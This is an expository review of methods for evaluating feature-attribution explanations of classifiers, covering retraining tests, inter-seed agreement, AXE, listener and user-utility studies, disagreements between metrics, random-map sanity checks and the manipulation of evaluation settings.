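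The prediction also failed on a larger model, the ImageNet-trained transformer SwinT, where integrated gradients did hardly better than random. The team blames integrated gradients itself, and gives the example f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)². At the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the method gives both inputs a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. This explanation may be right, but the team treated a surprising result as evidence against ROAR in one experiment and against integrated gradients in another. Maps with known amounts of added noise, like those in *F-Fidelity*, would be a more independent check.

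### Whether an adapted model is still the model being explained

Retraining and fine-tuning make the fill familiar by changing the model, so the score no longer comes from the one the map describes. Arras and colleagues object that removal tests use different inputs from those the model receives in actual use, and retraining tests use a different model, which can make comparisons between techniques misleading. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as measuring how well a technique finds a dataset's key features, because ROAR's score comes from a series of new models.

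Suppose the original classifier responds only to the first of the two barks, and a map correctly highlights it. After the test removes that bark from every recording, a retrained classifier learns to use the second. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct map gets a poor score.

Hooker and colleagues accept that retraining produces a different model. They argue that if accuracy falls much further than it does with random removal, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. But the results on the bird photographs weaken this argument, because removing a random rectangle also made accuracy fall much further than removing random pixels did.

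The defence of partial adaptation is stronger. Cai and colleagues argue that the frozen layers of KAFT-C still extract the same features, so a high accuracy shows that the kept parts contain what the original model extracts. The last layer only has to adjust to the new surroundings of the kept parts. However, the frozen layers may extract features that the original last layer ignored, and the retrained one could use them. The risk is greatest for classifiers like the one that Dumpis and Virtanen built by adding a new last layer to a frozen AudioSet network, because retraining that layer would replace everything the classifier had learned for its own task.

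Leaving the model unchanged also introduces error, because a model reacting to a strange input isn't behaving as it does in use either. Whether this is worse than the error from adapting the model depends on the model and the fill. Film-review classifiers hardly needed adaptation, while the ImageNet network, with its accuracy of 0.5%, gave almost no usable information without it.

A developer can avoid the choice by blanking out parts of recordings when training the classifier that will be deployed, so that the adapted model is the one in use. In the comparison of the two PANNs networks, training with SpecAugment, which blanks with zeros, roughly halved how much the off-axis change varied between versions of the same clip when the fill was silence, from 14.6 to 7.5. It made little difference for the average and noise fills, so the developer would have to test with the same fill as in training.

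## Tests of repeatability, prediction and usefulness

Some tests need neither a mask nor an altered recording. They check whether a repeated measurement gives the same answer, whether the highlighted features are enough to predict the model's output, or whether people understand the model better after studying the explanation, all of which should be true if the explanation is good.

### Repeating the measurement

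In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Interspeech 2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues borrow two terms from psychological testing. A measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture, which for attribution maps largely means faithfulness. It is reliable if repeating it under similar conditions gives the same result. They argue that a method has to be reliable before its validity is worth studying.

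The team trained the speech model wav2vec2 nine times for each of three tasks, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The tasks were to recognise a speaker's gender, to tell 40 speakers apart, and to work out the action, object and location in a spoken command. The models were at least 99% accurate and almost always agreed with each other. Shen and colleagues therefore assumed that all nine relied on similar features, so a reliable technique should highlight the same parts of a recording for each. They call their score inter-seed agreement (ISA):

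ISA = average over recordings of |topᵢ ∩ topⱼ| / |topᵢ|

Here topᵢ is the 20% of parts that rank highest in the map for model i. Nine models give 36 pairs. In the invented bark clip, the top 20% is segments 6, 7, 10 and 15. If a second model's map ranked segments 6 to 9 highest, the agreement would be 2/4, or 0.5. Random maps would average about 0.2.

The team varied four choices:

- the technique: plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, or feature ablation, which blanks one part at a time
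- the form of the input: the waveform, the spectrogram, or the output of the model's first layers
- the grouping of the scores: none, 20 ms frames or whole words
- for LIME and feature ablation, whether to remove 10 ms pieces or whole words

Most combinations scored below 0.6. Integrated gradients was generally the most reliable, but it stayed under 0.5 for most tasks, and LIME on short pieces did barely better than shuffled scores. Grouping the scores afterwards did not help, which surprised the team because grouping should smooth out small differences.

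Agreement rose to an acceptable level only for spoken commands, and only when the team removed whole words. Shen and colleagues suggest that a command's meaning depends on particular words, so only removing one of those words changes the output, which leaves little room for disagreement. A speaker's gender or identity is audible throughout a recording, and each model may use different cues. Having fewer parts to rank can't fully explain the improvement, because the gender and speaker tasks remained unreliable with the same word segments.

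The test's main weakness is that it assumes the nine models work alike. If a dog barks twice and one model responds to the first bark and another to the second, two perfectly faithful maps would not overlap. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, provide some evidence that agreement between maps depends on the task. They trained 200 copies of a text classifier per dataset with different seeds and explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which involves no random sampling. When a single first name determined the class, the maps of 100 equally accurate models agreed almost perfectly. When the absence of that name determined the class, the correlation between one model's map and the average of the others fell to about 0.7. The technique was the same in both cases, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the technique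 is noisy.

High agreement between seeds can also be misleading, because a technique's own bias raises it without making the maps more accurate. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared techniques on text models trained with ten seeds and found that at least some techniques favour certain kinds of words or positions regardless of the model.

A narrower test avoids the problem of different models by running one technique several times on the same model and input. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) calls this repeatability and averages the similarity between a map and its M repeats:

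Repeatability = 1/M × Σₘ sim(u, uₘ)

Here u is the original map, uₘ is the m-th repeat and sim is a similarity measure such as rank correlation. LIME can score low because it draws altered copies of the input at random. Integrated gradients on a fixed model always scores 1, so the test can only detect inconsistency in methods that involve randomness.

### Predicting the model's output from the top features

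Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for evaluating explanations:

- Local contextualisation: the evaluation should allow the best explanation to differ from one input to the next.
- Model relativism: it should also allow the best explanation to differ between models. A mask drawn once per recording breaks this principle.
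- On-manifold evaluation: the score should depend only on how the model treats realistic inputs. Tests that remove or distort parts of the input break this principle.

The AXE framework counts an explanation as good if its top features are enough to recover the model's output. For each input, the evaluator keeps only the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs, and finds the k other examples in the dataset that are closest on those features. The evaluator then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the input. The AXE score is the share of inputs for which the prediction is right. Because the neighbours are real examples, the evaluator never has to make up values for the discarded features.

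Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses only the first of two features and returns 1 when that feature is above zero. The table shows a small version of their example, with k = 3. The model returns 1 for the input to explain, (2.0, 2.0).

| Example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Model's output | Distance on feature 1 | Distance on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | −1.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
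| B | 1.8 | −2.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| C | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | −2.0 | 2.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| E | −1.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| F | −2.2 | −2.0 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

If an explanation ranks feature 1 first, the nearest neighbours are A, B and C, which all have output 1, so the prediction is correct. If it ranks feature 2 first, the neighbours are D, E and C, and the majority output is 0, which is wrong. The evaluator has to exclude the input itself from the search. Otherwise, with k = 1, the input would be its own nearest neighbour and every explanation would get a perfect score. The published algorithm does not state this step explicitly.

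In a real case, four techniques gave conflicting explanations of why a network predicted that a patient had diabetes. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4.

The main experiment tests whether AXE can detect fairwashing, which means hiding a model's use of a protected attribute such as race. Rawal and colleagues copied a known attack on LIME and SHAP. The model in this attack uses race or gender for every real person, but switches to an irrelevant feature for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. Both techniques then report the irrelevant feature as the important one.

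The team built ten such models from one lending dataset and two criminal justice datasets. For all ten, AXE scored the correct explanation higher (0.955 to 1.000) than the false ones (0.680 to 0.765). They compared AXE with two scores that measure how much the output changes when the evaluator disturbs some features. The score based on disturbing the features ranked important failed for three models, and the one based on disturbing those ranked unimportant failed for seven. The attack works against these scores because, like LIME and SHAP, they run the model on unrealistic inputs.

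This is an easy case for AXE because each model depends on a single feature. A feature that matters only in combination with others, such as a suppressor variable, would look useless with n = 1. Rawal and colleagues suggest computing AXE for every value of n and taking the area under the curve, which partly solves this problem.

A more serious limit is that AXE's only information about the model is its outputs on the dataset. Suppose one lending model uses race and another uses postcode, and each postcode in the data contains applicants of only one race. If the two models give every applicant the same answer, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both, although they work differently. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues say that an evaluation should favour different explanations for models that reach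 similar predictions by different mechanisms. AXE cannot do this when the predictions are identical. Changing an applicant's race while keeping the postcode would distinguish the models, but no such applicant exists in the data and AXE never runs the model on new inputs, which is also why it resists fairwashing.

The two papers cover only tabular data, in which a column means the same thing in every row. Segments of different sound recordings don't correspond in this way, so finding neighbours by segment would be meaningless. A developer could apply AXE to features that are comparable across clips, such as average pitch or the presence of a bark, but that would evaluate a different kind of explanation.

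### What listeners prefer

Many researchers ask people what they think of an explanation. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024) developed L-MAC, a network that selects only the parts of a recording that keep a classifier confident, producing a sound that people can play. In one version, they fine-tuned the network to stay closer to the original recording, which improved the sound quality.

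Fifteen people rated explanations of nine recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. Four recordings came from the website for L2I, an earlier technique, and five were new mixtures of two sounds. The participants saw the predicted class and rated how well each explanation matched the part of the recording associated with that class. The team also asked them to pay attention to audio quality. The table gives the ratings and two faithfulness scores, which the team computed on a larger set of mixtures. Selective fine-tuning applies the adjustment to fewer recordings.

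| Technique | Rating, L2I's recordings | Rating, new mixtures | Average increase, % | Input fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 0.81 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 59.8 | 66.7 | 37.6 | 0.70 |
| L-MAC, selectively fine-tuned | 63.7 | 67.2 | 45.9 | 0.74 |
| L2I | 55.1 | 50.8 | 5.0 | 0.35 |

Listeners preferred L-MAC to L2I, and L-MAC also had better faithfulness scores. Among the three versions of L-MAC, though, the one listeners rated lowest had the best faithfulness scores. The differences in ratings are small given that there were only 15 listeners, but they show that explanations that sound better can be less faithful.

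The question also measures plausibility, because participants judged whether they could hear the named class. Software that isolated the dog in every recording without consulting the classifier would get high ratings. For the classifier trained on happy speech with planted coughs, a cough would get low ratings as an explanation, even though it would reveal the fault. A high rating does show that people can make sense of an explanation, which they have to do before they can use it.

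People are even less suited to judging whether an explanation is correct for synthetic speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they suspected were synthetic. The participants detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance. But they rated real and synthetic recordings differently on qualities such as clarity and expressiveness, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising what it meant.

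Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, had a language model write explanations of why recordings were fake. The model received either the audio alone or the audio with evidence from attribution techniques applied to one or three detectors. Twenty people, who were told that every recording contained synthetic speech, each rated 30 explanations, six for each of five recordings, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also chose a favourite for each recording. Because the recordings came from PartialSpoof, the team could also compare the times given in the explanations with where the synthetic speech actually occurred.

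| Evidence given to the language model | Correctness rating | Specificity rating | Times chosen as favourite, out of 5 | IoU with the synthetic stretches | Share of time ranges entirely inside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 3.15 | 1.90 | 0.35 | 0.269 | 0.049 |
| LIME, one detector | 3.35 | 3.50 | 0.65 | 0.157 | 0.811 |
| All techniques, one detector | 3.90 | 3.55 | 1.05 | 0.242 | 0.492 |
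| All techniques, three detectors | 3.85 | 4.30 | 1.50 | 0.134 | 0.295 |

People most often chose the explanations based on three detectors, although these overlapped least with the synthetic stretches. They also rated these explanations the most specific, so they may have rewarded detail without being able to tell whether it was accurate. The explanations based on audio alone overlapped most, but only because they marked overly long stretches. Li and colleagues released the version based on a single detector, which had the best balance of scores.

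Telling people that every recording was fake made the task easier, but it meant they never had to decide whether to believe the detector, which is when an explanation matters most. A persuasive explanation of a false alarm could do harm, and this study design cannot measure that harm.

### Whether people learn to predict the model

A stricter test measures what people can do after seeing explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with a classifier's answers, and some also saw attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures without maps, so the maps could not give the answers away. The utility score is the accuracy of people who had seen maps divided by the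 accuracy of those who had not, combined over the rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. A separate group saw control maps that did not depend on the classifier.

| Maps shown | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
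| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the first task, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, and Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped people significantly. In the second, it separated two plant families by details of their leaves, and plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped. None of the maps helped with two species of fox that the classifier often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows people where to look, such as a fox's ears, but not which feature there matters.

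The team also compared utility with the deletion score and found no positive link. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful techniques were among the best on deletion. With only six techniques per task, this is weak evidence about faithfulness scores in general. The deletion score also has problems with the values used to fill deleted regions, so its poor match with utility doesn't show that usefulness and faithfulness are unrelated.

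A map can fail to help people for reasons other than its quality. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people maps from SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, as well as artificial maps designed to be simple and to point strongly to the answer. They found no significant improvement with any of the maps when people chose between models or predicted how a model would respond to a changed input, though people did describe the models more accurately. If even a nearly ideal map doesn't improve the result, the test can't distinguish good techniques from bad ones.

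The value of an explanation also depends on what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two studies in which people made decisions with help from a model. Explanations helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because in the second task they added little to what people could work out themselves. A usefulness score therefore applies to a particular technique, task and group of users, and may not hold for other tasks.

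*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies on images, found that automated scores typically disagree with the results when people use the maps. Neither the L-MAC nor the deepfake study asked people to predict what the model would do. Such a test would be easy to design for sound. Listeners would hear several explanations, then predict the classifier's answers for new recordings.

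### Sparsity and smoothness

Some scores use only the map. One common score, complexity, is the entropy of the attributions, where pᵢ is the share of the total that falls on part i:

Complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Lower is better, because people find it easier to read a map that highlights a few parts. Sparseness scores also reward concentrated maps. Smoothness can mean that neighbouring parts have similar scores, or that the map changes little when the input changes slightly. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, use the second meaning in their reliability index:

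ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Δ is the average distance between the original map and the maps produced after small changes, such as added noise or a slightly updated model.

A map can do well on all of these scores without describing the model. The bark map has a complexity of 1.54, while a sham technique that always puts all the weight on the first 100 ms of a clip has a complexity of 0, the best possible. The sham map is also smoother, since its jumps between neighbouring segments add up to 1.0, compared with 1.3 for the bark map. Because it never changes, its ERI is a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues intend their index to complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them. Mutual information and a similar statistic score well on the index, but they measure how features relate to the output across a whole dataset and do not explain individual predictions.

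L2I has a setting that controls how much of a recording it keeps. When Paissan and colleagues raised it, the maps' complexity score improved from 5.50 to 0.98, but input fidelity fell from 0.15 to 0.02. *LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of L-MAC whose explanations had a worse complexity score than the original's, about 10.5 compared with 4.7. Nineteen listeners nevertheless preferred two of its three settings to the original, and those settings also had better input fidelity (0.87 and 0.91, against 0.42).

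A developer can catch techniques that ignore the model by replacing the model's weights with random values, one layer after another, and checking whether the maps change. When Paissan and colleagues did this with a sound classifier, L-MAC's maps soon lost their original focus, but Grad-CAM's hardly changed. Sarpong and Commey describe this check as necessary but not sufficient. It would catch the sham technique but not one that drew new random scores every time. Running a technique twice on the unchanged model would expose random scores, so the two checks work best together.

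## Why evaluations rank the same methods differently

Evaluations often rank the same attribution methods differently. On the drum clips, SHAP came first when the test removed highlighted segments and last when it used event times, and the two noise tests on the deepfake speech detector favoured different methods. Some researchers regard the scores as imperfect measurements of one quality, in which case better tests would agree. Others think the scores measure different qualities, so even perfect tests could disagree. A developer who takes the first view should look for the most accurate score, while one who takes the second has to decide which quality matters.

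### Three scores that can reverse each other

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores measure different things. They call two scores rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the scores rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They prove that every pair of scores among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness is rank-non-equivalent, using one small model with four features that are each present or absent.

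| Features present | Model's score |
|---|---|
| all four | 20 |
| all but feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 8, 17, 18 or 19 |
| only 1 and 2 | 1 |
| only 1 and 4 | 5 |
| only 2 and 3 | 7 |
| only 3 and 4 | 6 |

Three maps give different explanations of the score of 20. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions, while infidelity removes one feature at a time.

| Map | Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
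|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map does best on one metric. Map A assigns each feature the exact drop in the model's score when that feature is removed, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so map A has the worst sufficiency, 20 − 1 = 19. Map C has the best comprehensiveness, also 19, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2.

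The reversals between sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from interactions between features. If each feature added a fixed amount to the model's score, removing a set of features would lower the score by the same amount that keeping only that set would preserve, so the two metrics would always rank sets of the same size identically. Infidelity could still rank imperfect maps differently, because it also depends on the sizes of the attributions.

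The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are. They were rare in Zhou and Shah's (2022) *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, which compared five techniques and a random map on a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over every number of removed or restored words, gave almost the same ranking. LIME was best on both, SHAP came next, and only integrated gradients and occlusion swapped places. These averages over many short sentences could hide reversals on single sentences. For the deepfake speech detector, the conflict remained after averaging.

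### The three parts of a faithfulness score

Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness score by three choices: which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how the evaluator combines the results. They rebuilt eight published scores from these choices, and each rebuilt score ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table shows four of the eight.

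| Score | Altered inputs | Favourable reaction | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | the selected parts are missing | the score falls a lot | one comparison |
| Sufficiency | only the selected parts remain | the score stays high | one comparison |
| Infidelity | random changes | the score changes by the amount the map predicts | mean squared gap |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of a fixed size are missing | larger falls go with larger total attributions | correlation |

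The description covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes ROAR.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores differ because an attribution map can be read as several different claims about the classifier. A developer who sees a high attribution on segment 6 of the bark clip might conclude that the classifier needs that segment, that the segment alone is enough to produce the answer, or that removing it would lower the output by 0.40. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Faithfulness means that the claim is accurate, but it doesn't determine which claim to test. If they are right, no single score is correct, and the developer should choose one that fits how people will use the map.

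The argument shows that the scores define different quantities, but a score can still measure its own quantity badly. Suppose two evaluators remove a bark from a recording to test whether a classifier depends on it, and one fills the gap with silence while the other uses noise. If their answers differ, the likely cause is measurement error, since fills can add evidence of their own. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of fill is part of the question or part of how it is measured.

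### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to a case where the law requires faithfulness. US lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with Shapley values, and the bank later filed a patent application for the method. The method combines related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. It then divides the difference between the two scores among the factors and reports the ones with the largest shares.

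Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt this procedure as a faithfulness score, which involves two choices that need justification. The reference profile is the easier one to justify. A refusal notice explains why the lender didn't approve the application, so the reference should be close to the approval threshold. One of the official examples supports this by comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although the researchers illustrated it with a stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

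Sharing out an effect that several factors cause together is harder. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both occur. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, regardless of other factors. The Shapley method gives the short history and the heavy credit use 2 each, so a notice listing the top two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But if the credit-use figure was a mistake, correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

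Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also disagree in this example on whether the Shapley notice is better than one that names credit use and late payments. Setting the named factors to their reference values lowers the log-odds by 5.5 for the Shapley notice and by 7 for the other, so the other notice scores better on comprehensiveness. If only the named factors keep the applicant's values, they account for 5.5 of the total of 9.5 in the Shapley notice and 3 in the other, so the Shapley notice scores better on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to correct, while someone checking whether the stated reasons alone would have justified the refusal needs sufficiency.

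Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting supports a reference near the threshold but does not settle how to treat joint effects. Knowing an explanation's purpose therefore narrows the choice of score but doesn't always determine it.

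### Testing the scores for consistency

The measurement view has led researchers to test the scores themselves. An early example is Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, who borrowed their checks from psychological testing. They treated each picture as a rater that ranks the attribution techniques, and measured how well the pictures agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

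α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every picture gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance.

The study compared four attribution techniques, with an edge detector as a trivial control, on one network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It used AOPC, removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first, and a score that correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of removing that pixel alone. Removed pixels were replaced with an average colour or with random colours. Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, for AOPC with the highest-ranked pixels removed first and replaced with the average colour. With random colours, the same score had an alpha of 0.22.

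The two removal orders also produced opposite rankings. SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input did best when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, and the edge detector did best when the lowest-ranked were. This is partly because an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with an average colour removes little information.

Correlations between scores, computed across pictures for each technique, give some support to both explanations of the conflicts. AOPC scores computed with the two fills had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.77, so the fill introduced some error. The correlation between AOPC and the single-pixel score was only 0 to 0.34, which suggests that they measure different things.

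A low alpha does not always mean the score is at fault, because the best method may differ from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues caution that they tested a single model, and they present their results as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable. Fresz and colleagues, who adapted two of these checks for their mosaics, add that a reliable score need not be valid. For example, a score that always ranked an edge map first would have a perfect alpha.

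Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, extended the comparison to 13 scores and eight datasets. They confirmed that the scores seem to measure different properties, and found that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. DeepSHAP did not always do better than DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which needs less computation. They recommend that developers compare methods on their own data and model.

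### Checking scores against planted shapes

Data with a known answer can show which of two conflicting scores is right, which consistency checks can't do. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes had backgrounds from the same collection, so the background gave no information about the class. The four networks they trained reached about 99% accuracy.

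The team applied ten attribution techniques, measured how closely each map matched the shape, and checked which mask-free scores correlated best with this match. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose reference score comes partly from removing body parts. Average drop, which multiplies the picture by the map and records the loss of confidence, had the lowest correlation on both datasets. ROAD, computed here as the gap in confidence between removing the lowest-ranked and the highest-ranked pixels, had a much higher correlation.

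The best score on the shapes was the team's own, ARCC. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

ARCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD ]

Coherency is the correlation between a method's map for an image and the map it produces after the evaluator multiplies the image by the first map. Complexity here is the map's average value, from 0 to 1. An older score, ADCC, has the same form but uses 1 minus the average drop instead of ROAD.

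The difference matters for trivial maps. One control assigned 0.5 to every pixel except one set to 0 and one set to 1. Suppose these two pixels are always the same, so coherency is 1, and the dimmed picture lowers the classifier's confidence by 10%. ADCC is then 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73, a good score for a map with no information. If ROAD is 0.02, ARCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 50) = 0.06. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this control scored well on average drop and ADCC but poorly on ROAD and ARCC.

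ARCC also depends on the sizes of the attributions, while ROAD depends only on their order. When the team raised a map's values to the power of 1/8, which makes the map much more diffuse but keeps the order of the pixels, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

The evidence for ARCC over ROAD is weaker than the evidence against average drop. Many of the planted shapes are small, which favours ARCC because it rewards concentrated maps. On FunnyBirds the two scores were about equal. The reference also counts every pixel of a shape as important, although a network could recognise a triangle by one corner. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures lack the variety of natural scenes.

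### Random maps with good scores

One kind of check needs no planted shapes, because a map of random numbers is wrong for any model. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) used such a map in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, which compares ten metrics and five attribution methods on three satellite image datasets. The networks had to list the types of land in each image, such as forest or farmland.

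They also rated how reliable each score was. Their software made small changes to the input or the network that left the predicted class the same, and larger ones that altered it. A reliable score should stay nearly the same after the small changes and get worse after the large ones. The rating combines these checks, with 1 being perfect. The table shows six of the scores. Reliability is averaged over all three collections, and the other results come from one of them, DeepGlobe. The software scaled every score so that higher is better.

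| Score | What it measures | Reliability | Random map | Range of the five techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | largest change in the map after slight noise | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Average sensitivity | average change in the map after slight noise | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.41–0.69 |
| Random logit | difference between the maps for two classes | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.22–0.83 |
| Iterative removal of features | fall in confidence as whole regions disappear | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.65–0.68 |
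| Faithfulness estimate | correlation between attributions and falls in confidence | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Rank accuracy | overlap with the marked land | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.44–0.48 |

Random maps beat all five techniques on average sensitivity and random logit. They also beat LIME and occlusion on the local Lipschitz estimate, which had the highest reliability. The two faithfulness scores had low reliability ratings but ranked random maps last in all three collections. Klotz and colleagues recommend using the most reliable scores to choose techniques, but these results are a reason to also require that a score ranks random maps below the attribution techniques.

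Rank accuracy got one of the lowest ratings because farmland or forest can fill a whole image. The mask then covers the entire image, so every attribution map scores perfectly, even if the network changes.

For the removal of whole regions, the reliability rating also varied with the fill and the order of removal, from 0.58 to 0.75. It was highest when the fill was the average value and the lowest-ranked regions were removed first. An edge detector ranked first with the same removal order in Tomsett's study, so a setting that works for one kind of picture may not work for another.

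Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, found less reason to trust faithfulness scores. They applied 14 scores to nine techniques and three trivial controls: random numbers, an edge filter and a blob in the centre. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with one. No faithfulness score consistently ranked all three controls low, and one ranked the blob best or worst depending on the dataset. Random maps failed the faithfulness tests on the satellite pictures but passed some of them in this study, so a developer can't rely on someone else's check of a score.

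### Choosing the settings to get a result

When many settings are acceptable, an evaluator can look for the ones that favour a particular technique. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) demonstrate this in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* by comparing two evaluations that differ only in the fill. Both use a faithfulness score on handwritten digits, for which lower is better.

| Technique | Score with noise | Score with blur | Ranks | Mean rank |
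|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 | 3, 1 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation ranks last when removed pixels are filled with noise and first when they are filled with a blurred version of the image. Both fills are common, so a paper that reported only the blur results would not look suspicious.

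Wickstrøm and colleagues describe two forms of manipulation. An evaluator can search for the setting that gives one method its best score, or for the setting that maximises its lead over the other methods. The evaluator chooses the fill, how many pixels to remove at each step, how to normalise the attributions, and whether to summarise the results by an area or a correlation. With three acceptable options for each of these four choices, there are 81 possible evaluations. An evaluator who tries a few settings and keeps the one that seems to work can cause the same distortion unintentionally.

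Localisation metrics have at most one setting, so Wickstrøm and colleagues consider them harder to manipulate. But anyone evaluating a sound classifier still decides how wide to draw the mask, and that choice can change a score just as much.

Their remedy, the Mean Resilience Rank, ranks the techniques across many settings instead of one. This makes it harder to get a desired result, but the evaluator still chooses which settings to include. With only the two fills in the table, plain gradients would come first by mean rank. If someone added two more strengths of blur that gave the same ranking as the first, layer-wise relevance propagation would come first instead, with a mean rank of 1.5 against 1.75 for plain gradients. Publishing the ranking for every setting along with the average would let readers see the effect of such choices.

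Averaging a method's ranks across different ways of filling in removed features makes sense, because the resulting scores all measure the same thing. Averaging across comprehensiveness and sufficiency makes less sense, because a method that ranks in the middle on both may be a poor choice for every use.

A method can also rank first because its developers optimised it for the score. Zhou and Shah wrote a search program that ranks the words one at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It tries to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. On the film reviews, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME. They see these results as a reason to use the search directly, since it also did well on several other tests.

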